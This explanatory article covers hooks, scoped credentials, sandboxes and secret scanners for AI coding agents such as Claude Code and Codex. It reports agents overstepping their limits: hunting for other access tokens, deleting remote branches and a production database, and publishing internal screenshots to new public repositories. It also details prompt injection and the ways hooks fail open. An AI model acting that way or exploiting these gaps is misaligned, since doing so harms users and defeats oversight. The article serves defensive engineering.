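# Hooks and scoped credentials for AI coding agents: how they work and what they guarantee

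## What are hooks and scoped credentials, and why do coding agents need them?

Hooks and scoped credentials are two ways to limit what an AI coding agent can do. A coding agent is a language model that works on software by repeatedly choosing an action, such as reading a file or running a command, and using the result to choose the next one. A hook is a program that runs at a fixed point in this loop, regardless of the model's output, and can inspect, block or record what happens there. A scoped credential is a password-like value that an outside service accepts only for specific resources and actions, and usually only for a fixed time.

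Agents need such limits because of the access they have. The AI company Anthropic tells users that its coding agent, Claude Code, can run any command they could run from the terminal. A developer's terminal is often logged in to a code host, a cloud account and a database or two, and an agent working in that terminal can use all of those logins.

### One small task, step by step

The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, runs the model in a loop, carries out actions and applies limits. A tool call is a request from the model for the harness to do something. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) counts a system as a harness only if it has a loop, a set of tools, some management of what text the model sees, and at least one control that does not depend on the model obeying it.

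Anthropic illustrates the loop with a developer who asks Claude Code to fix the failing tests in `auth.ts`. The model requests a shell command, `npm test`, and the harness runs it and returns the output, which lists three failures. The model then asks to read the source and test files, edits the source, and runs the tests again, and they pass. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call. If the developer also wanted the fix committed and pushed to the team's repository, the model would request `git commit` and `git push`, and the push would change something outside the developer's machine.

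A secret (a password, API key, private key, or anything else that grants access to whoever holds it) can enter at almost any of these steps. The developer may paste a key into the request, the model may open a configuration file that contains a database password, or a failing test may print the machine's environment variables. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the harness appends each tool's output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). If a test prints a key, the harness therefore sends that key with every later request until it condenses the history. Claude Code also saves each message and tool result in a plain-text file on the user's disk. If the model copies the key into the code, the commit stores it and the push exposes it to everyone who can read the repository.

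An agent can do damage at several points in the sequence. Even `npm test` can do damage, because it runs whatever code the repository's test scripts call, normally with the developer's rights. File edits are the easiest to reverse, because Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it. Anthropic offers no such undo for remote systems such as databases, deployments, or the repository the agent pushes to.

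### Where the harm comes from

An agent's "blast radius" is the most damage it could do with the access it has. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides risk into the blast radius and the likelihood of a failure. Safeguards and training have made failures less likely, but the blast radius has grown as models have become more capable and companies have given them more access.

One risk is a careless or malicious user who tells the agent to skip an annoying check or run a destructive command that the user doesn't understand.

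A model can also take an unwanted route to its goal. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from an internal incident log. One agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Another, asked to "clean up old branches", issued a command to delete branches on the remote server. Both were attempts to complete the assigned task. Better models will not necessarily fix this, because Anthropic finds that they make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding ways around unwritten restrictions.

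The remaining source is an outside attacker, who may use conventional attacks on the harness or text that the agent reads. Prompt injection is text that reaches the model and makes it follow an attacker's instructions. It can be in a README file in somebody else's repository, a web page, or the output of a tool. An honest user can also introduce it by pasting in a prompt that a stranger sent.

### Two controls, two questions

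A hook controls whether the harness carries out a step, while a scoped credential limits what an outside service will accept from the agent. For example, a hook can stop an agent from pushing to a shared repository by checking the `git push` command and blocking it before the harness runs it. With a scoped credential, the command runs and the request reaches the code host, which rejects it because the agent's token only permits reading.

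A hook runs inside the harness, so it has access to the command, file, and directory involved in a step. It can apply a team's own rules that no outside service offers, such as requiring tests to pass before every commit. Anthropic presents hooks as a way to make certain actions happen every time, without relying on the model to choose them. OpenAI suggests using them to catch API keys that people paste into prompts and to run a validator, which accepts or rejects the work, when the agent finishes a turn.

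A refusal stops only one step, though, and the agent carries on. The model receives the rejection as text and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, treats this as intended behaviour. This is useful when the agent can finish the job without the sensitive file, but much less so when the user objected to the action's whole aim.

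A credential's limits apply to every request that uses it. The code host checks the token in the same way whether the request came from a shell command, a script the agent just wrote, or an MCP server, which is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. These limits are coarse, because a token that permits pushes also permits bad ones. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, the user's own credentials stay in the computer's keychain, and the virtual machine that runs the agent's code gets a per-session token with reduced rights. Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's credentials.

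Written instructions, approval prompts and sandboxes do neighbouring jobs, and people often confuse them with these two. The unwanted push shows the difference.

| Control | Who or what decides | What happens to the push |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a project file | The model | The model reads the rule and will probably not request the push |
| Approval prompt | The user | The harness waits for a yes or a no |
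| Hook | A program that the harness runs | The harness does not run the command |
| Sandbox with network limits | The operating system or a proxy | The command runs but cannot reach the code host |
| Scoped credential | The code host | The request arrives and the host refuses it |

### Why written instructions are not enough

Most teams start with instructions, since these require only a text file. Claude Code loads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of each session, many other agents load one called AGENTS.md, and developers fill these files with build commands, conventions and prohibitions. Anthropic describes the contents of CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration", meaning that the model weighs them along with the other text it reads. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) says the model can fail to follow such a rule in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or when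 a file the agent opens contains a prompt injection. It recommends hooks and permissions for anything that must never happen.

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents comply with instruction files. They gathered 621 versions of these files from 268 repositories and 6,541 commits that agents had made under them, then generated small scripts to test whether a commit obeyed a given instruction. Average compliance was 59.8% across the 2,053 instructions they could check. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none of them.

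These numbers are rough. Half of the instructions had three relevant commits or fewer, and about a quarter had exactly one, so many of the 0% and 100% rates rest on a single observation. When the researchers inspected 94 of their scripts by hand, 27 did not test what they should have. The sample is mostly coding, testing and documentation conventions, because following an instruction such as "run the linter" leaves no trace in a commit. Only 18 of the instructions concerned security. So the study does not measure how often agents break a rule like "never touch production". It does show that agents do not always follow written rules, even explicit and checkable ones.

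Written instructions are hard to enforce partly because people word policies loosely, while enforcement has to act on specific system actions. *ActPlane* (2026) aims to bridge this gap. Instructions also don't remove the agent's ability to do what they forbid. McDaniel (2026), who has a product to sell, gives an example in *AI Coding Assistants Are Unpredictable. GitGuardian AI Hooks Give You Control*. An agent deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS even though it had instructions to be careful with destructive operations.

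### Why asking the user is not enough

The older safeguard is to ask the user for permission. When Claude Code launched, it could read freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a shell command or using the network. Usage data later showed that users approved roughly 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic concluded that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them, a pattern known as approval fatigue.

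Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are inattentive. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a 97% approval rate, along with better evidence from an experiment. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, the text of one permission prompt was changed partway through each session to show a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic has an interest in this result, because its own automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers with no code of their own at stake may also click faster than a developer would at work. Still, users in the same data rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, so they do push back when the question seems worth reading.

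Approval prompts often give users little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. Careful review of the finished code does not make up for careless approval, because the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in that code, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out.

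Frequent prompts also drive people to remove the safeguard. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits nearly anything. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

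### Sandboxes and automatic reviewers

Both companies responded by cutting the number of actions that need permission and by letting software answer most of the requests that remain.

A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system or a virtual machine places on the files and networks a process can reach. The agent can work within those limits without asking for permission. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files, restricts writing to the project's folder and blocks the network by default. Anthropic reports that it reduced permission prompts by 84%. Many tasks need some network access, so sandboxes usually come with egress control, a set of rules on which destinations the agent can contact or which requests it can send. In its own offices, OpenAI (2026) lets Codex contact expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

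Codex can now have a second model, instead of the user, review actions that go beyond the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues give a snapshot of 10,000 actions, in which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and the second model reviewed the other 720. It denied seven, and three of those ended with a question to the user. Claude Code's equivalent, auto mode, became the default on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026.

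Such a reviewer does not tire, but it is still a model and can misjudge. Anthropic reported that an early version of its reviewer let through 17% (about nine) of 52 risky actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. Trębacz and colleagues say that their reviewer does not guarantee security. A hook that applies a fixed rule always returns the same result for the same command. Anthropic also offers hooks that let a model decide, but those lack this advantage.

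Sandboxes also have gaps. Bolin notes that Codex applies its sandbox only to its own shell tool, so MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. A sandbox must allow some outside access for the agent to do useful work. The agent that fixed auth.ts cannot push its commit unless the egress rules let it reach the code host. Once they do, the scope of its credential determines which repositories there it can change.

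## How does a hook work, step by step?

A hook usually consists of a small script and an entry in a settings file that specifies when in the agent's loop to run it. At that point, the harness pauses, runs the script with a description of what is about to happen, and acts on the script's output.

Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes Claude Code as of 22 November 2026, and OpenAI's *Hooks* describes Codex as of 26 May 2026. Both products change monthly, so the details below apply to those dates unless otherwise noted.

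### One blocked push

Suppose the agent that fixed `auth.ts` now requests a single shell command, `npm test && git push`, but its team wants only people to push code. The team adapts an Anthropic example that blocks `rm -rf` and puts this configuration in the project's `.claude/settings.json`.

```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PreToolUse": [
      {
        "matcher": "Bash",
        "hooks": [
          {
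            "type": "command",
            "if": "Bash(git *)",
            "command": "${CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR}/.claude/hooks/block-push.sh",
            "args": []
          }
        ]
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

`PreToolUse` is the event that triggers the hook. It fires after the model has written a tool call and before the harness carries it out. The matcher limits the hook to `Bash`, the shell tool. The innermost block is the handler, which specifies what to run, and its `if` line further limits the hook to git commands. Claude Code checks each part of a compound command, so the `git push` after the `&&` starts the script, but `npm test` alone would not.

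Claude Code passes the script a JSON object on standard input, the channel through which a command-line program receives text. In shortened form it looks like this:

```json
{
  "hook_event_name": "PreToolUse",
  "permission_mode": "default",
  "cwd": "/home/user/my-project",
  "tool_name": "Bash",
  "tool_input": { "command": "npm test && git push" }
}
```

The full object also holds a session identifier and the path of the conversation's transcript, so a script can look at more than the command. This one only searches the command for `git push`. It finds the text, prints a denial and exits with code 0:

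```json
{
  "hookSpecificOutput": {
    "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
    "permissionDecision": "deny",
    "permissionDecisionReason": "Only people push to this repository"
  }
}
```

Claude Code reads the denial, cancels the tool call and passes the reason to the model. The tests don't run either, because the hook allows or denies the whole tool call. The model will probably request `npm test` by itself and then tell the user that they need to do the push themselves.

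If the script had found no push, it would have printed nothing and exited with code 0. The call would then still have gone through the usual permission rules and prompts, because exiting with code 0 doesn't approve it. To approve a call, the script has to return `allow`, which skips most permission prompts. It can also return `ask`, which prompts the user to decide, or `defer`, which pauses an unattended run so that the program that started it can decide.

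A hook can also change the call. If the script returned `allow` with an `updatedInput` field containing `npm test`, Claude Code would run the tests but not the push. Claude Code checks its permission rules against the rewritten command, so it still blocks a rewrite that a rule forbids.

The mildest response a hook can give is `additionalContext`, text that the harness adds to the conversation. For example, it can tell the agent that a file is generated and that the agent should edit its source instead. Anthropic advises writing this text as a statement of fact, because text that looks like a system command can trigger the model's defences against prompt injection. The model then shows the text to the user instead of using it.

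Codex accepts almost the same configuration and the same denial. In May 2026 its documented format had no `if` filter, so a Codex hook script would have to pick out the git commands itself.

Mistakes in the selection step are easy to miss because they produce no error. In Claude Code, a matcher made only of letters, digits and a few other ordinary characters has to equal the tool's name exactly. It treats any other matcher as a regular expression, a pattern that can match part of a name. The matcher `mcp__memory` therefore matches none of the tools on an MCP server called "memory"; matching all of them requires `mcp__memory__.*`. Codex treats every matcher as a regular expression. An `if` line on an event that doesn't involve a tool stops the hook from ever running.

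Anthropic calls the `if` filter "best-effort". When Claude Code cannot work out which commands a shell line will run, it runs the hook anyway. Anthropic still recommends its permission rules over hooks for a hard allow or deny.

### The main events in order

Claude Code had 33 events in November 2026 and Codex had ten in May. Six that they share cover an ordinary session.

`SessionStart` fires when a session opens or resumes. Teams use it to give the model the current branch or a list of open issues. In Claude Code, a `SessionStart` hook can also set environment variables for later shell commands, but it cannot block anything. The model's first response waits until these hooks finish.

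`UserPromptSubmit` fires before the model receives a prompt. A hook can reject the prompt or add context to it, but in Claude Code the hook cannot rewrite the prompt. Claude Code fires this event for prompts that a person types, for scheduled tasks, and when a background subagent (a helper agent that the main agent started) reports back.

`PreToolUse` fires next, before the action happens, so it is the main place to stop one. It fires whether or not the call would need the user's permission. In Claude Code, it also fires for tool calls that subagents make. Some actions never trigger it, so a check here cannot block them.

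`PermissionRequest` fires only when the harness is about to ask the user for permission, and a hook can answer in the user's place. Claude Code ignores exit code 2 on this event and acts only on a JSON decision. A script that blocks pushes under `PreToolUse` may therefore fail to block them under `PermissionRequest`. An `allow` from the hook does not override a permission rule that denies the call.

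`PostToolUse` fires after the tool has run, so a hook cannot prevent or undo anything the tool did, but it can change what the model sees of the result. If the hook returns `block`, Codex replaces the tool's result with the hook's feedback, while Claude Code puts the feedback next to the original result. Returning `block` is therefore enough to keep a leaked key from the model in Codex, but in Claude Code the script has to supply a replacement in `updatedToolOutput`. Claude Code fires `PostToolUse` only when a tool succeeds and has a separate event for failures, while Codex also fires it after shell commands that end in an error.

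`Stop` fires when the model has finished responding, so teams use it to run end-of-turn validators. If the hook blocks, the harness makes the agent continue working. Codex turns the hook's reason into a new prompt, such as a request for another pass over the failing tests. It also passes the script a `stop_hook_active` field, which shows whether a `Stop` hook has already extended the turn, so the script can avoid an endless loop.

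To halt the agent altogether, a Claude Code hook can return `"continue": false`. This overrides whatever else the hook returned for the event.

### Exit code 2 blocks, exit code 1 does not

A script can answer with its exit code instead of printing JSON. An exit code is the number a program gives the operating system when it ends. By convention, 0 means success and any other number means failure, but Claude Code departs from this by treating failure codes differently. Exit code 2 blocks the action on events that can block, and the model receives the script's error output as the reason. Exit code 1 normally produces an error notice for the user, and the action goes ahead.

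A hook that exits with code 1 does not block the command. Crosley calls this "the single biggest hook footgun" in *Claude Code Hooks Explained*, which he checked against Anthropic's documentation on 1 July 2026. It matters most when a script crashes. A Python program exits with code 1 on an unexpected error, so a policy script that crashes while checking a command lets that command through.

The table shows what happens to a tool call in Claude Code after different results from a `PreToolUse` script. The last column applies if the hook's configuration sets `onFailure` to `block`, an option Anthropic added in version 2.1.295.

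| Result of the script | By default | With `onFailure: "block"` |
|---|---|---|
| Exit code 0, no output | Goes on to normal permission checks | Same |
| Exit code 0, valid JSON denial | Stops | Stops |
| Exit code 0, a line of other text before the JSON denial | Goes on to normal permission checks | Same |
| Exit code 2 | Stops | Stops |
| Exit code 1, no JSON | Goes on to normal permission checks | Stops |
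| Exit code 1, valid JSON denial | Stops | Stops |
| Exit code 0, broken JSON | Goes on to normal permission checks | Stops |
| Missing script or timeout | Goes on to normal permission checks | Stops |

The third row can happen by accident, because some developers' shells print a greeting or a version number whenever they start. If that line comes before the script's denial, Claude Code treats the output as ordinary text instead of JSON. With exit code 0, this counts as success, so the `onFailure` option doesn't help. A script that only needs to deny actions is safer with exit code 2, which blocks the action regardless of what the script prints, even a JSON `allow`.

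A script can also fail to report a denial. A shell script normally exits with the exit code of its last command, so if it runs a policy check and then successfully writes a log entry, it exits with 0 even if the check returned 2. Anthropic's example avoids this by ending the script as soon as the check fails. A denial can also be missed if the script leaves the decision to a background process, because Claude Code stops reading output shortly after the script exits, and a denial that arrives later has no effect.

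### When a hook breaks or stalls

A check fails open if the action proceeds when the check breaks, and fails closed if the action stops. Hooks in Claude Code mostly fail open. For example, if the path to a hook's script is mistyped in the settings file, the script never runs, the user gets a notice, and the agent carries on.

When a hook fails open, the call is still subject to Claude Code's permission rules and to the sandbox, if there is one, and the user may still get a prompt. But in a session that skips permission prompts, the broken hook may have been the only safeguard against the push.

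Timeouts follow the same pattern. A command hook gets 600 seconds by default in both products, though Claude Code allows only 30 seconds on `UserPromptSubmit`, where a stuck script would hold up every prompt. At the limit, Claude Code cancels the script and discards its output, so a stalled check can delay an agent for ten minutes and then let the tool call through. Anthropic warns against relying on a stalled hook to block a tool call.

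Claude Code can also run a hook by sending the event to a web service and reading the decision from the reply. To refuse an action, the service must return a success status and put the denial in the body of its reply. If it returns any HTTP error, even 403 ("Forbidden"), Claude Code treats the hook as failed and by default lets the action go ahead.

With `onFailure: "block"`, command and web hooks fail closed in most of these cases. Hooks that call an MCP tool don't have this option, so the action proceeds if the MCP server is down or the tool returns an error. The option also has no effect on `Stop` hooks, because blocking there sends the model back to work, and the model cannot repair a hook that won't run. If an end-of-turn validator crashes, the turn therefore still ends.

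Some hooks are exceptions and already fail closed. If a hook that runs before a model change times out, Claude Code cancels the change. Applications built with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for embedding Claude Code in other software, can register a function as a hook, and a timeout in that function blocks the tool call. On Windows computers without Git Bash, a program that supplies a Unix-style shell, a failed command hook can block a call that the same hook would let through on a Mac. Installing Git for Windows switches the hook back to failing open. Anthropic's fix is to set `onFailure` explicitly.

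According to the May 2026 documentation, Codex could read an `ask` answer from a `PreToolUse` hook but did not support it. OpenAI states that Codex marks such a hook as failed, reports the error and continues the tool call. Codex does the same if the hook returns `"continue": false`. Both answers are valid in Claude Code, so a script that makes Claude Code ask the user before every push could let Codex push without asking.

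Under `PermissionRequest`, by contrast, Codex fails closed if the hook returns any of three fields that OpenAI has reserved for later use. *Codex CLI Hooks* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Codex failed open when a hook crashed, timed out or returned invalid JSON.

What happens when a hook fails depends on the kind of failure, so it makes sense to break a hook on purpose before trusting it. Anthropic suggests testing `onFailure` by pointing the hook at a script that doesn't exist and asking for a harmless command such as `ls`. If the option works, Claude Code refuses to run the command.

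### When several hooks match

A user, a project and an organisation may each have hooks for the same event. Both products combine them, so adding a project's hooks does not remove the user's. All matching hooks start at about the same time, so one hook cannot stop another from starting, and a hook's script cannot depend on another hook having finished.

If `PreToolUse` hooks disagree, Claude Code broadly follows the strictest answer: `deny` takes precedence over `defer`, then `ask`, then `allow`. In Codex, any denial blocks a permission request. If no hook denies it and at least one returns `allow`, Codex skips the prompt. If no hook decides, Codex asks the user as usual.

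A new hook can never cancel another hook's denial, but it can loosen the controls in other ways. An `allow` removes a prompt that the user would otherwise have seen. In Claude Code, a `PermissionRequest` hook can also return changes to the permission settings, including a rule that allows similar commands in future. A rule saved this way can outlast the session.

Some hooks run in the background and don't decide whether an action goes ahead. Both products support this for command hooks, and it suits logging because the agent doesn't have to wait. Vaughan (2026), in *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0*, explains that Codex gained this option in August 2026, with up to eight background hooks per session. If one of them returns a denial, Codex ignores it without an error, so a blocking hook that a team marks as `async` to save time can no longer block anything.

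### Hooks that ask a model

Some rules, such as "Don't push work that looks unfinished", are hard to write as a script. For these, Claude Code offers prompt hooks, which send the event and a question to a model and take its answer as the decision. It also offers agent hooks, in which a subagent can read and search files before it decides. Anthropic still labelled agent hooks experimental in November 2026.

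A hook that uses a model to judge commands can give different verdicts on the same command, unlike a fixed rule. The text the model judges may also include material an attacker wrote, such as a commit message the agent copied from elsewhere, so prompt injection is a risk for the judge as well as the agent. `onFailure` is not available for either type.

A model's judgement works better alongside a fixed rule than in place of one. A team can run a script that blocks pushes to the main branch, together with a prompt hook that has a model assess everything else. Because a denial overrides an approval, the script's block stands whatever the model decides.

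Prompt hooks also take longer than a text search. By default, Claude Code limits prompt hooks to 30 seconds and agent hooks to 60. It runs at most twelve of them at once for an event. In May 2026, Codex could read both types in its configuration but skipped them, so a prompt hook copied from Claude Code would have checked nothing.

### How the products compare

Other coding agents also have hooks. According to GitHub's *Automating with Hooks*, GitHub Copilot runs them at the start and end of a session, when the user submits a prompt, and before and after a tool call. Each hook in GitHub's examples has one script for Linux and macOS and another for Windows, and Copilot runs the one that matches the computer's operating system. *Agentic Software Engineering* reports that hooks in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, can log, modify or block an operation before it goes ahead. AgentOps'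 *Codex Hookless Lifecycle* mentions session-start, session-end and stop hooks in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent.

The dates in the table are those of the documentation, and a dash marks a missing detail.

| Product | Events | Handler types | What hooks can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (November 2026) | 33, from session start to session end | Shell command, web request, MCP tool, prompt to a model, agent | Prompts, tool calls, permission requests, the end of a turn, and some others such as a change of model |
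| Codex (May 2026, with August additions) | Ten in May | Shell command; MCP tool from August | Prompts, permission requests, the end of a turn, and many shell, file-edit and MCP calls |
| GitHub Copilot (undated) | Session start and end, prompt, before and after a tool | Shell command or script | A hook before a tool call can decide its permission |
| Cursor (undated) | Before an operation | – | Operations that have not yet run |
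| OpenCode (undated) | Session start, session end, stop | – | – |

Events with similar names can behave differently across products. Hugging Face's *Hook Events and the Agent Lifecycle* describes the Codex events, as of June 2026, as intentionally close to Claude Code's, which makes scripts easier to share. But a script can run in both products and still protect only one of them, as the `ask` example shows. A plain denial before a tool call is the most portable response, because Claude Code and Codex accept the same JSON for it and both also accept exit code 2.

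### From 2025 to late 2026

Claude Code had hooks first. By October 2025, Anthropic's documentation described `PreToolUse` and `PostToolUse` hooks, with matchers for shell commands, file operations and web access.

Codex followed with experimental hooks in March 2026. *Codex CLI Hooks Deep Dive* (Vaughan, 2026) lists only three events that could trigger a hook at that point: session start, submitted prompt and end of turn. A hook could reject a prompt but could not stop a tool call. Hooks for tool calls came soon afterwards, but at first they did not cover file edits. A user reported that gap on 3 April, and a fix arrived within two days.

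*Codex CLI Hooks Graduate to Stable* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that version 0.124, later in April, turned hooks on by default whenever Codex found a hooks file and extended them to MCP tools. According to *Codex CLI Hooks After GA* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI declared hooks ready for general use on 14 May.

OpenAI's documentation lagged behind. According to its page on 11 May, users still had to turn hooks on with an experimental setting, and hooks did not work on Windows. On 26 May, the new page listed hooks as on by default and included a separate command option for Windows.

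The changes have not slowed since. Codex reached version 0.170.0 on 18 November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes*, 22 minor versions after the one that introduced background hooks. Claude Code's rules for failed hooks are also recent. A project's settings file can set a hook to fail closed, but versions before 2.1.295 don't support that option, so if a colleague is running an older version, the push goes through even when the hook is broken.

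## How well can hooks find secrets in prompts, files and outputs?

A hook can keep a secret from the model only if the secret passes through an event that the hook covers and the hook's scanner recognises it. Hooks can cover most of the ways text reaches a coding agent. Recognising a secret is harder, because a database password can look like any other word.

### Which event receives which text

Suppose the developer who wants `auth.ts` fixed pastes a database password from their machine into the request. A `UserPromptSubmit` hook that scans for secrets can reject the prompt before the password reaches the provider, the company that runs the model. Codex ignores matchers on this event, so the hook runs on every prompt.

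If the agent asks to read a configuration file that contains the password, a `PreToolUse` hook receives the file's path but not its contents. The hook's script can open the file and scan it before allowing the read. A `PostToolUse` hook can instead scan the contents after the read, and it can still withhold them because the harness has not yet sent them to the provider.

Command output can be scanned only after the command runs, because nobody knows beforehand what `npm test` will print. Claude Code reports failed tool calls through a separate event, so the scanner has to cover that event too. Otherwise it never receives the output of a failing test, which is a likely place for environment variables to be dumped.

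MCP servers need a check in each direction. A `PreToolUse` hook receives the model's arguments before they are sent to the server, and a `PostToolUse` hook receives the server's response.

According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex's tool hooks in May 2026 intercepted only simple shell calls, did not fully handle a newer shell mechanism called `unified_exec`, and did not cover web searches. Text from web searches and some shell calls could therefore reach the model unscanned.

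Prompt and tool scans both miss instruction files, because the harness loads them itself at the start of a session. Radware's *The New .env* describes live keys in files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md. Radware repeatedly found a note on how to fix an "API key invalid" error. A `SessionStart` hook could read the instruction file and warn the user about any keys in it.

| Where the secret is | Event that can scan it | Has the provider already received it? |
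|---|---|---|
| A pasted prompt | `UserPromptSubmit` | No |
| A file the agent reads | `PreToolUse` if the script opens the file, otherwise `PostToolUse` | No |
| A command's output | `PostToolUse`, plus the failure event in Claude Code | No |
| An MCP server's answer | `PostToolUse` | No, but the MCP server has it |
| An instruction file | `SessionStart` | No, but in Claude Code the hook can only warn |
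| A command or edit that the model writes | `PreToolUse` | Yes, because the model wrote it |

A "no" in the last column helps only if the hook finishes its scan and the harness waits for the answer.

### Patterns and checksums

The simplest scanners search for known formats. Many services start their keys with a fixed prefix, so a short regular expression can find them. For example, `AIza[0-9A-Za-z_-]{35}` matches Google API keys. This kind of search is very fast.

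However, a pattern cannot show what a key is for. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) gives Google's keys as an example. A key for Google Maps is meant to appear in the code of a public web page, while a key for Gemini, Google's language model, lets its holder run up a bill. Both start with `AIzaSy`, so a scanner that relies on the prefix must either raise false alarms on Maps keys or miss Gemini keys.

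Some keys also contain a checksum, a few characters computed from the rest. GitHub's classic personal access tokens end in six such characters. The scanner repeats the computation and discards any candidate whose ending doesn't match. A random string has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of passing, so the check removes nearly all accidental matches, including most placeholders in documentation. It doesn't remove revoked tokens, because their checksums are still correct.

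Passwords have neither a prefix nor a checksum, because people choose them freely. A scanner can look for the text around a password instead, such as `password =` in a configuration file. It then has to distinguish real passwords from placeholders and variable names.

### Shannon entropy

Scanners can also look for strings that seem random, since services usually generate keys at random. Shannon entropy measures how evenly a string uses its characters:

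H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is one character's share of the string, and the sum runs over each distinct character. The result is in bits per character.

The string `password` has eight characters. Two are "s", and the other six each appear once. The "s" contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 bits, and each of the others contributes 0.125 × 3 = 0.375 bits, so H = 0.5 + 6 × 0.375 = 2.75. The string `q7Rz2LmX9vKc4TbW` has sixteen different characters, each with a share of 1/16, so H = log₂ 16 = 4. A scanner with a threshold of 3.5 would flag the random string but not `password`.

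The score does not depend on the order of the characters, so `abcdefghijklmnop` also scores 4. A string of n characters can score at most log₂ n, so even a random eight-character password cannot score above 3. A threshold that suits long keys therefore misses every short password.

Source code also contains many random-looking strings that are not secrets. For example, Git identifies each commit by a string of 40 hexadecimal digits, which usually has an entropy above 3.5 bits per character. A coding agent may read dozens of these strings in a session. Scanners therefore tend to combine entropy with another clue, such as a variable name that contains "token".

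### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to judge whether a candidate is a real secret. It can use the surrounding text, so it may recognise an ordinary word as a password from how the code uses it. GitHub has long found passwords difficult to detect with conventional programming and has turned to AI to find them.

In October 2026, GitHub added an AI password detector to the check it runs when someone pushes code, according to Pogorelec's *GitHub adds AI to catch passwords before a code push* (2026). The detector uses ModernBERT, a compact language model that classifies text instead of writing it. GitHub wanted fewer false alerts and lower running costs, according to Pogorelec's *GitHub adopts cheaper AI model to catch secrets developers leave in code* (2026).

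Ozturkler and Fu (2026) report in *GitHub's model for secret detection* that the classifier cut median scan time by 86% and raised a measure called weighted acceptance by 11.5%. The time saving would matter even more in a hook, because the developer has to wait for every scan. The acceptance figure doesn't measure how many secrets the model missed, because users can accept or dismiss only the alerts they receive.

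A classifier's mistakes can be hard to predict. When a pattern fails, a developer can read the pattern to see why, but can rarely tell from a classifier's score why it was wrong. A classifier may also do worse on text unlike its training examples, which may include few shell commands or chat messages if it was trained on source files.

### Asking the service that issued the key

A scanner can test a candidate key most directly by using it to send a harmless request to the service that issued it. The reply shows whether the service still accepts the key. Truffle Security, which makes the open-source scanner TruffleHog, tested every candidate in its study this way on 27 and 28 July 2026, and 543,699 worked.

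A live check removes expired keys and made-up examples from the alerts. It still flags some working keys that are harmless to publish, such as a Maps key. It can't confirm a password for a database on a private network the scanner can't reach. If the service is down or rate-limits the scanner, the check can't show whether the key works.

A live check makes the hook wait for a network request. If the service is slow, the scanner can run past Claude Code's 30-second limit for prompt hooks and let through a real key that a pattern match alone would have blocked. It is safer to block on the pattern match and use the live check afterwards to decide how urgently someone has to replace the key.

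### Text in another form

All of these methods work on the text that the scanner receives, which harmless processing may have changed. For example, Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on groups of servers, stores its secrets in base64, an encoding that turns data into letters, digits and a few symbols. If an agent prints a key in this form, the output doesn't show the key's usual prefix. A scanner can decode common formats before searching, but it cannot try every possible encoding. A script may also split a key across two lines.

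Images are a larger gap. Glow's *PixelLeak* identified more than 13,000 internal images in public GitHub repositories, from developers at over 300 organisations. *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (Heaton, 2026) explains how they got there. Developers had asked agents to attach before-and-after screenshots to proposed code changes, but GitHub's command-line program could not attach pictures, so some agents created a new public repository, put the screenshots there and linked to them.

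The images included customer billing records and an internal payments console. Text scanners do not read images. Heaton also notes that 93% of the cases were in repositories under an employee's personal username, where a scan of the company's GitHub account would not find them. A hook could have caught many of these cases by checking for the command that creates a public repository, without reading the images.

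### Why most alerts can be false

A scanner's recall is the share of real secrets that it finds, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Developers mostly notice its precision, which is the share of alerts that point to real secrets. Precision depends on recall, the false-alarm rate and how rare secrets are.

The following example uses invented numbers. A team sends 20,000 prompts, and 100 of them contain a secret. The scanner has 90% recall, so it finds 90 secrets and misses 10. It also has a 1% false-alarm rate, so it flags 199 of the 19,900 harmless prompts. About 31% of the alerts (90 of 289) are real.

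| Recall | False-alarm rate | Secrets found | Secrets missed | False alarms | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 10 | 199 | 31% |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 1 | 199 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 10 | about 20 | 82% |

Because nearly all prompts are harmless, the share of alerts that are real depends heavily on the detector's false-alarm rate and barely on its recall. So a detector that seems accurate in a test with equal numbers of secrets and harmless strings can be annoying in daily use.

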